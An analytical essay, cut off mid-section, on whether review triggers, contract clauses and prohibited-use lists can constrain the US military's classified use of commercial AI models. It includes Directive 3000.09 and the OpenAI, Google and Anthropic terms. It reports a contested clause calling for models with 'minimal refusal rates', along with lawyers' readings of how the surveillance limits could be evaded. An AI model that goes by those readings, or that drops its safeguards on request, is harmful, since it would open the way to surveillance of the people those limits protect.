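# Can review procedures and prohibited-use lists constrain military AI when its use is classified?

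## Rules, triggers and secrecy: the background

The American armed forces now run commercial AI models, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Grok, on classified networks. Written rules govern how they may use these models. A prohibited-use list, which can come from government policy, a contract or the supplier's own terms, names purposes for which nobody may use a system. Other rules allow a use only after a review, a required examination that ends in a recorded decision. Legislators' staff, the engineers who built the model, researchers and reporters can check whether anyone follows such rules on an unclassified system, but most of them cannot see a deployment on a classified network at all. Can the rules still constrain the military under those conditions, and could outsiders tell whether they do?

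Review procedures and prohibited-use lists can constrain military AI when its use is classified, but the constraint depends mainly on people with access to the classified information, and it is limited by how independent they are of the commanders whose decisions they check. People without access can sometimes read the rules but can seldom establish whether anyone obeyed them.

### Classification and access

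Presidents have set most of the American rules on official secrets by executive order, and Congress has added statutes on particular points, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The basic text is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published in full by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees how agencies apply it. An official with classification authority may classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also belong to a listed category. The categories include military plans, weapons systems and operations, as well as the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems,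 so many military uses of an AI model could qualify. Where the official can set no earlier date, secrecy lasts ten years by default and up to 25 for more sensitive material, long enough for any model in service today to become obsolete.

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, so on paper, misuse of a model is never a reason for secrecy. The order encourages "authorized holders", people who already have the information lawfully, to challenge improper classification. Outsiders can request declassification or release under the Freedom of Information Act, but they have to do so without knowing what the file contains. An agency may classify a document even after receiving such a request, if the agency's head, the deputy or a designated senior official directs the decision.

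The order sets three conditions for access to classified information: an agency has found the person eligible (this is the clearance), the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs to know the information. A colonel with a Top Secret clearance but no part in an operation therefore has no right to see its classified papers.

Some classified information has protections beyond those of the three levels. *DoD Information Security Program*, a department-wide Department of Defense manual, distinguishes three categories: "collateral" information, which the ordinary rules of its level protect; sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods; and information in special access programmes. A special access programme has stricter secrecy rules than its level requires and a controlled list of people who may know of it. An agency admits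 people individually, which is called "reading them in". Only a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, may create such a programme on their own authority. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it.

Some of these programmes are acknowledged, meaning that the public knows they exist but not their details. AcqNotes' *Special Access Program*, a reference page on defence procurement, contrasts them with unacknowledged programmes, whose existence the government does not disclose. An older security supplement from the Department of Defense lists "waived" programmes as a further protection level. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office is entitled to access, but an agency head may restrict it to the director and one other employee,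 or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programmes. One person without staff can read a file but would find it much harder to audit a software system used by thousands.

### Impact Levels 6 and 7, and the agreements of 1 May 2026

The Pentagon uses a separate scale for cloud computing, set out in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for the department's networks. The guide defines four Impact Levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if someone stole them, altered them or cut off access to them. Levels 2 to 5 hold unclassified information. Level 6 holds information up to Secret. The supplier must keep Level 6 information on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other customers, and users reach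 it through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or an equivalent approved circuit.

DISA's guide contains no Level 7 and does not cover missions above Secret. According to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, a change log for an earlier edition, the editors deleted a section on clouds above Secret "to alleviate confusion". The Level 7 label is still in use, though. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes it as the standard for clouds that handle Top Secret material.

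These levels are about protecting data. DISA first grants a cloud service a provisional authorisation, then an official on the military customer's side accepts the remaining risk and issues an authority to operate. Both steps are reviews with recorded decisions, but an official can find a network fit for Secret data without deciding what a model on it may be used for. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a company's Impact Level 6 approval what limits, if any, apply to use.

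On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on networks at both levels. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first version of the announcement was published. The agreements permitted "lawful operational use". The department described the purposes in one general sentence about synthesising data, understanding situations and helping "warfighter decision-making", and named warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations as the areas the effort would serve.

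Reporters could add little that day. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details, and the outlet noted that the department gave no dates or sums. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorisation. An unnamed source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) described human-oversight language in one company's agreement. The department did publish usage figures of 1.3 million personnel and tens of millions of prompts in five months, but these cover GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, and do not measure classified use.

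Details of the contracts have emerged slowly since then. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that the department had provided "virtually no details" of them. She asked for the full terms of all eight, and whether the department uses AI at any stage of target selection. Her letter doesn't rule out that officials told a committee more in private. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained only by suing. Many are heavily redacted. The papers stem mostly from July 2025 prototype deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Only one of the contracts, with OpenAI, reflects a deployment on classified networks.

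Officials volunteer some facts when it suits them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved away from Anthropic, a developer that had fallen out with the department over contractual limits. He added that users of Maven, a military platform from the contractor Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. The public therefore knows the suppliers, the networks and one of the platforms, but not what tasks the AI is used for.

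### Why armed forces keep deployments secret

Militaries have real reasons to keep their uses of AI secret. An enemy who learns which system sorts a commander's imagery, and what it looks for, can work out how to hide from it. Commercial models make this easier, because anyone can rent something close to the military version and practise against it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, says that information with too little protection can expose a capability or a plan, and that an adversary can piece together sensitive facts from details that look harmless. The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not, so even a bare inventory of AI uses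 might lawfully be secret.

Officials also object to outside approval on practical grounds. They told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier before or after the fact. Much of the work is probably routine. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the department is "a world of paper" and that the models could help with forms, briefing papers and talking points. She called the May agreements overdue.

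Not every secret is necessary. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying information. According to his memorandum, which DefenseScoop reviewed, the present procedures cause incorrect classifications and delays in releasing information that erode public trust. An Air Force notice from August lists frequent over-classification among the faults. The case for secrecy is strongest for targets, methods and the timing of operations. It is weaker for the text of a rule, or for the number of reviews held and waivers granted in a year (a waiver is a named official's recorded decision that a rule need not apply in a given case). Some case for secrecy remains even there, since an enemy can learn from a published prohibition which threats it no longer needs to worry about.

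### Triggers and the five links

Most of the rules at issue work through process-based triggers, which are written conditions that, once met, oblige someone to hold a review, seek approval, notify an overseer or stop. The secrecy system uses them too. If an agency wants to reclassify information that it has already declassified and released, its head must approve the step in writing and promptly report it to the National Security Advisor and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office. Nothing physically prevents an official from skipping these steps, so the rule depends on people noticing that they are in the situation it describes and then doing what it requires.

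A technical limit, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, works without anyone having to notice that a trigger has been met. But a filter can act only on the request itself, and a supply clerk and someone planning a strike could ask the same question about a truck's route. A rule about outcomes might instead hold a commander answerable for unlawful deaths, whatever tools the staff used. Such a rule doesn't require a forecast of how the technology will develop, but someone must still learn of the deaths and trace them back to a decision. Triggers are more sensitive to context than filters and apply earlier than rules about outcomes, but they depend on people at every step.

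For a trigger or a prohibition to stop a harmful use, five things have to happen:

1. A rule forbids the use or sets a condition for it.
2. Someone recognises that the rule applies to the case at hand.
3. The responsible body holds the review.
4. Someone monitors the use and reports what goes wrong.
5. The breach has consequences, so that the use stops or changes.

If each link holds with some probability, and the links are independent of each other, the chance that the system catches and corrects a breach is the product

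P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5.

"Breach" here must include uses that the rule-makers meant to stop but failed to cover, or the first link would always hold. Even if each of the five links has a fairly high probability, say 0.8, P is about 0.33, and about two in three breaches would escape. The 0.8 is illustrative, but whatever the values, P can never exceed the probability of the weakest link. Reformers who made one link perfect while the other four stayed at 0.8 would raise P only to 0.41.

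The assumption that the links are independent is doubtful, because a single decision to move a project into a special access programme may shut out the lawyer who would have recognised the problem, shrink the pool of possible reviewers and shorten the list of people who receive reports. If those three links fall to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.8, P drops to 0.08. Averages across all deployments hide how much worse the system performs in tightly held ones. Suppose that half of all deployments are fairly open, with every link at 0.95, and half are tightly held, with every link at 0.65. The average for each link is still 0.8, and the system catches about 44% of breaches overall, which is more than multiplying the averages would suggest. But it catches 77% in the open half and 12% in the tightly held half.

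The chain also omits leaks and whistleblowers, which can expose a misuse that every formal review missed. P does not measure deterrence either, although people who expect a review may never attempt the forbidden use.

Secrecy also makes P hard to estimate from outside. Ten breaches with a P of 0.08 and a single breach with a P of 0.8 produce the same expected number of corrected cases, 0.8. A reporter who hears of one breach or none therefore cannot tell whether breaches are rare or oversight misses most of them.

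### Three positions for an overseer

Commanders, programme managers and military lawyers review deployments from inside the chain of command. They have the best view of a deployment and can stop it fastest, but they answer to the same leadership that wants the system to work. Even if their reviews are entirely honest, outsiders cannot verify that.

A cleared overseer outside the chain of command is someone who has both the clearance and the specific permission to see a programme, and whose career does not depend on the people running it. Inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of government departments), some members and staff of congressional committees, and judges who hear secret cases can all fill this role, but only for the programmes they have permission to see. A committee aide who has a Top Secret clearance but has not been given access to a special access programme knows no more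 about it than the public does, and may not even know it exists.

Uncleared overseers include most company staff, most legislative staff, researchers, journalists and the public. They are the most independent of the three groups but the least informed, and they depend on published rules, lawsuits, leaks and what officials choose to say. They don't automatically learn what cleared overseers know, because the nondisclosure agreement binds cleared overseers like everyone else with access. Warren therefore asked the Pentagon to answer her questions in unclassified form as far as practicable.

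## What prohibited-use lists say and whether a breach could be recognised

A prohibition can stop a harmful use only if its wording covers that use and someone can recognise it when it happens. Since 2024, American officials and AI suppliers have written several lists of prohibited uses for military and intelligence work. Most deal with surveillance of Americans and with weapons that fire without human approval. The lists differ in what an overseer would have to find to show a breach, and under one of them perhaps no finding would be enough.

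### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The longest list, in the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine uses of AI by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments with national security systems. Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Three prohibitions were closer to military work. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. They also could not remove the human from actions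 critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

An overseer with access could easily have checked some of these rules, for example by looking for the warning on an intelligence report. Other rules depended on motive, so an agency that tracked a group of protesters could have answered that it did so partly because one of them had threatened violence, and not "solely" because they protested. According to a footnote, nobody could enforce the framework against the government in court. The list was public, and department heads who added prohibitions had to publish them too, although they could put some in classified annexes.

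That list has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" could mean. The White House justified the change in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

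NSPM-11 has a much shorter list. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Unlawful surveillance is already prohibited, and the ban on unauthorised surveillance does not cover anything the agency's own leaders authorise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive offers nothing comparable to the old prohibitions and risk practices. The directive does call for a new governance policy within 90 days, but it also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues by the same deadline, so part of what replaces a public list may be secret.

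### "Any lawful use"

By June the department had already begun to remove suppliers' limits on how it used their models. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) published an order from Secretary Pete Hegseth to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under that language, suppliers cannot restrict military use beyond what the law requires. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

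Hegseth's main reason was speed. He described military AI as a race and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its users intend. He wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to negotiate separate limits for each. He also objected to developers tuning models to an ideology, which he said interferes with truthful answers. NSPM-11 later added that no company should be able to switch off or degrade, without the government's approval, a system that troops depend on.

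Another argument for the standard is democratic. When a company's usage policy is the only thing that prevents some harmful use, citizens have no vote on that policy and the company can change it. Some critics of military AI accept part of this argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, says in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's obligation.

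Under "any lawful use", the Constitution, statutes and treaties still apply, but the supplier no longer adds its own rules or interprets the rules alongside the government. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the government then becomes "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Tillipman also reads the phrase about usage constraints as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request limits a lawful application.

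The same memo weakened rules that exist only as department policy by creating a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo made no exception for the policy on autonomous weapons.

### The suppliers' clauses

Anthropic's two limits concern mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the company refused to drop them in favour of the new standard, and the talks collapsed. Nobody has published the clauses, so outsiders do not know how the contract defined the limits, and accounts of the clauses differ. Tillipman relays the company's position that its Pentagon contracts never included either use, which is not quite the same as a written ban. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026), who relies partly on unnamed sources, is confident that the 2025 contract contained explicit prohibitions. thezvi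 also points out that "domestic mass surveillance" has no standard meaning in American law.

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February and released extracts the next day. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language below them is narrower. It permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from "independently" directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws, and so appears to allow monitoring under some constraint. OpenAI says that cloud-only deployment and its own technical safeguards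 prevent what the wording might allow.

After protests from employees and users, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. Under this wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The wording also states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data. According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

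The wording of Google's contract with the Pentagon is known only at second hand. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays a report in The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the contract. According to that report, the contract, signed in April, allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Another clause denies Google any right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The statement on uses is ambiguous because "without appropriate human oversight" could apply to autonomous weapons alone or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the statement does not rule out domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

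None of the suppliers' lists prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Rosen makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, and Google's reported clause also covers only domestic surveillance. Most of the people a military model is likely to help watch are foreigners, so mass surveillance of them would not breach these lists.

### How the wording affects proof of a breach

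The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's March text makes the user's state of mind part of the rule. Military lawyers and commanders will usually be the first to judge it, because they approve the work. Tillipman objects that compliance then depends on how officials characterise a use rather than on its effect. If an analyst studying a foreign network receives a page about Americans, the department can call that page incidental. A lawyer whose comment thezvi reprints notes that criminal law ranks states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence, and that "intentionally" is near the top, so careless surveillance would probably not count. To show a breach, an overseer would need evidence of purpose, such as a tasking order or a prompt that names an American, because even many outputs about Americans would do little more than raise suspicion.

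There is still a reasonable case for the qualifier. Files collected for foreign intelligence incidentally include information about Americans, and a flat ban on any output about them could make the model useless for much legitimate work. Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental outputs or treat such outputs as events that trigger a procedure. An overseer could check the second option, a process-based trigger, by counting the Americans in the output logs, without having to prove what anyone intended.

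Tillipman notes that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could either limit the prohibition or merely reinforce it. She leans towards the first reading because OpenAI's agreement defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the government interprets. On that reading, the clause forbids only what was already illegal, and an overseer could demonstrate a breach only by showing that the department had misread the law. The most useful document would be the legal opinion the department relied on, which it need not publish. If the company disagreed, any formal ruling would probably come months or years after the use.

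OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that if the government loosens them later, use of its models must still meet the standards in force at signing. If that is right, the department cannot widen its own permissions by rewriting a directive. But thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions reject this claim, and sees a case for it only on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its date, 25 January 2023. The published extracts cite the surveillance statutes by year of enactment, such as 1978, which identifies an act but not which of its amendments count. No published sentence excludes later changes, though the unpublished text may contain one. Tillipman concludes that the public cannot assess how the freeze works without the full agreement. Even if the text of a law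 were frozen, the government could still change its interpretation of it. A freeze would also preserve whatever the law permitted in early 2026, including practices that critics want banned.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, viewed the March wording more favourably in comments that thezvi quotes. He said it significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons, and that it was hard to say anything definite without the whole contract. He thought that whether people find the extract reassuring will probably depend on whether they trust OpenAI's leadership.

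OpenAI's contract requires human control of weapons only where law, regulation or Department of War policy already does. To prove a breach, an overseer would have to show that a rule required human control in that case and that the model directed the weapon without it. The department writes most of the relevant policy, including Directive 3000.09, which, as Rosen notes, is an internal policy and not a statute. According to the department's summary, the directive requires designers to build the weapons it covers so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A department lawyer could argue that this differs from "human control", so the condition in OpenAI's clause seldom applies.

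The policy is also changing. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described as pending in late July. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine is unclassified, but the department has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. A reporter could therefore prove that a machine had fired without anyone's approval and still not know whether policy required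 approval.

A statute would give outsiders a firmer text to rely on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed one in June. The draft uses the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". If it became law, the department could no longer drop that standard by itself, but its officials would presumably still decide what counts as appropriate in a given operation.

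Google's wording, "is not intended for, and should not be used for", is weaker than any of these. Bullock told The Information that the phrase carries no legal weight, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. If he is right, it hardly matters who interprets the words, and even an official admission of such a use would not establish a violation. The wording may still have some practical effect if a military lawyer hesitates to approve a use that the supplier has called unsuitable.

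The phrase "appropriate human oversight" does not specify how much oversight is required. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, notes that it does not necessarily put a human between the identification of a target and the order to fire. A supervisor who watches a screen and can halt an attack might satisfy it, and so might an officer who approved the general plan that morning. The government decides what is sufficient, because Google has no veto over lawful operations. The contract does not say how long a supervisor must have for each target, so even an overseer who knew the exact time would have no figure to compare it with.

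Anthropic's lawyers had objected to similar wording a few weeks earlier. According to thezvi, the department offered to promise appropriate human oversight and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". The lawyers regarded those two words as a loophole. As thezvi reads the clause, the department might decide that an override was inappropriate because an enemy could seize it, which would void the promise. That is a legitimate military concern, and it explains why the department wants flexible terms. A clause requiring a person to approve every shot would be much easier to check, but it could rule out missile defences that have only seconds to respond.

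### A worked example: purchased location data

Suppose a military command has bought a file of phone locations from a data broker to study people who visit a foreign port. The file includes Americans' phones. On a Secret network, an analyst at the command asks a model to summarise the movements of every phone that visited the port twice in a month. The summary covers 40 phones, six of which spend most nights at addresses in the United States.

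Under the 2024 framework, the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights would probably not apply, because the analyst chose the phones for visiting a port. It might have applied if the place had been a mosque or a protest. The analyst would breach the framework's rule on intelligence reports by circulating the model's summary as finished analysis with no warning that it rested on AI alone, and anyone who saw the report could tell. But the framework no longer applies, and under NSPM-11 the surveillance is a breach only if it was unauthorised or unlawful. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, says that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans through commercially available databases. If the same holds for this command and its leaders approved the work, there is no breach.

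Anthropic's limit depends on the word "mass". Six Americans are not many, but the file may hold the movements of millions, and the limit might apply to what the model processes rather than to what it reports. This question seems to have been close to the centre of the dispute. According to thezvi, the department's last offer conceded several points but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, which Anthropic would not accept. The two sides would therefore probably have disagreed about this case even if they had known all the facts.

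OpenAI's February text bars only "unconstrained" monitoring, so any internal rule on how the analyst handles Americans' data might be enough to satisfy it. The March text explicitly covers commercially bought data, which makes it the strongest of the lists here. Carson nevertheless worked out how a hostile government lawyer might get around it:

1. The clause refers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in which "surveillance" is a technical term for acquiring communications with a device. Analysis of purchased records is not surveillance in that sense.
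2. "Tracking" implies that someone follows a particular target over time. A single question about which phones were in a certain place has no such target.
3. "Monitoring" also implies persistence, so a one-off search is not monitoring.

A weakness of this argument is that the parties added the words about purchased data for a purpose, and a court would be reluctant to read them as having no effect. Carson's lawyer could answer that they still stop an official from using purchased data to follow a named American for weeks. On that reading, the clause permits the analyst's first request but prohibits a second request for a daily report on the six American phones. Carson himself thinks the clause is an improvement if the department applies it in good faith.

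One part of OpenAI's arrangement avoids these arguments. If the analyst worked for the NSA, the use, whatever its purpose, would contradict the department's assurance about intelligence agencies, and an account record would prove it. On Bullock's reading of Google's reported wording, none of the facts would matter.

An overseer who wanted to decide the case under all the lists would need at least the following:

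| Fact | Why it matters | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| How many Americans are in the file and in the summary | Whether the surveillance is "mass" | The purchase order may be unclassified; the summary is on the Secret network and probably classified |
| What the analyst was looking for | "Intentionally", "deliberate", "intent or purpose" | Only people with access to the tasking order and the prompt, both probably classified |
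| Whether anyone searched for the same phones again | "Tracking" and "monitoring" | Only people with access to the query logs, probably classified |
| Which organisation the analyst works for | OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies | The agency may be public knowledge; the account records are on the Secret network |
| How the department's lawyers define "surveillance" | Whether the use is lawful and whether the clause covers it | The department, which may classify the opinion or withhold it as legal advice |
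| The full contract | Definitions, exceptions and the order in which clauses apply | The parties, and the public only in redacted form |

An overseer with clearance and permission to see this work could collect most of these facts in a day or two, and would then face a real but manageable legal argument. An uncleared overseer might obtain the purchase order, from the broker or through a records request, and learn that the command bought the data. That would show only that a breach was possible, because the overseer would not know whether a model ever processed the file.

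### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

The contract is the least sensitive item in that table. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages by suing, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Yet those pages show how hard it is for outsiders to find out even how a rule is worded.

Officials cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when they redacted the descriptions of what the Pentagon had added to its orders. The amended OpenAI contract of 27 February has a section titled "System Oversight", which might have helped explain how anyone would detect misuse, but Biddle reports that the government blacked out all of it. The papers on Google and xAI contained no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

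The sharpest dispute concerns a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, under which OpenAI was to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Suppliers can enforce a prohibition partly by having their models refuse requests, so the clause is directly relevant to how well OpenAI can enforce its red lines. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the clause probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also refer to a model that answers military users' legitimate questions about weapons, which the public version of ChatGPT refuses, but still refuses to help with domestic surveillance. The released paperwork does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

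It is also unclear whether the clause was ever in force. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed documents and no drafts, and no released page is marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version labelled P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that it might be a draft but could not explain why the department had released it, and then stopped replying.

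An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never agreed to such language, that it had rejected the department's draft, and that the signed agreement does not contain the phrase. The Pentagon denied only that the phrase appears in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Its denial would also be true if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. The contract of 27 February has a section under the same heading that could have helped settle this, but the government redacted all of that section's text.

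OpenAI's account may well be correct, since officials do sometimes release the wrong file. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in its reports. One page of the signed contract could settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon provided the final text when the reporters asked for it, so readers can't check either side's version.

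## Who decides that a review is due

Even a clearly worded process-based trigger takes effect only when someone decides that a case meets its condition. A rule that every autonomous weapon needs a review, for example, affects only the systems that someone has labelled autonomous weapons. In a secret programme, this decision usually falls to the programme's own managers or commanders, whose work a review would delay, and few people know enough to dispute it. They may describe an act or system as something the trigger does not cover. This relabelling need not involve a lie, because many cases are doubtful and the people deciding them have a reason to prefer one answer.

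### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense's main trigger for reviewing autonomous weapons is in its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

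Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. "Fielding" covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot skip the second approval by giving a deployed weapon that label. But the definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a service might be able to skip it by calling the deployment an experiment.

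A weapon reaches those officials only if it passes through four earlier questions:

1. Does the directive apply at all? It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, and any system that is not a weapon system.
2. Is the weapon semi-autonomous in all its modes? If so, it needs no senior review.
3. Does it belong to an exempt class of autonomous weapons? These include supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that protect deployed drones. They may fire only at equipment, not at people. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment are also exempt.
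4. Does an earlier approval cover it? A modified version needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside that approval.

The exemptions for defensive weapons have a sound purpose, but the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies answer the four questions first, because they must submit the weapons that need approval. A working group from the policy, legal and testing offices can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks. Under the directive, acquisition rules must require programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An overseer with a security clearance could check those records for doubtful cases, but the directive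 doesn't require anyone to publish the records or even say how many there are.

Any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

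The Pentagon seems never to have published a running count of reviews or waivers. The only figure it appears to have given is zero, in 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo" the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). The first version of the directive was then seven years old. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. Another possibility is that the services had put borderline weapons into exempt categories.

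Officials disclosed less when asked later. In January 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked an official whether any weapon had gone through a review. He replied that he could not comment on individual systems, although giving the total number of reviews would not have identified any. The organisation also wanted to know who determines that a review is due. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that in November 2023 a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

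The text did not change in 2025, and in mid-2026 the Arms Control Association still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the revision President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due by early September 2026. The department does not appear to have published one. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new edition sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. A new edition could also widen the exemptions, which the department can do by itself unless Congress passes the Senate committee's draft statute.

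### Whether the directive covers a model that proposes targets

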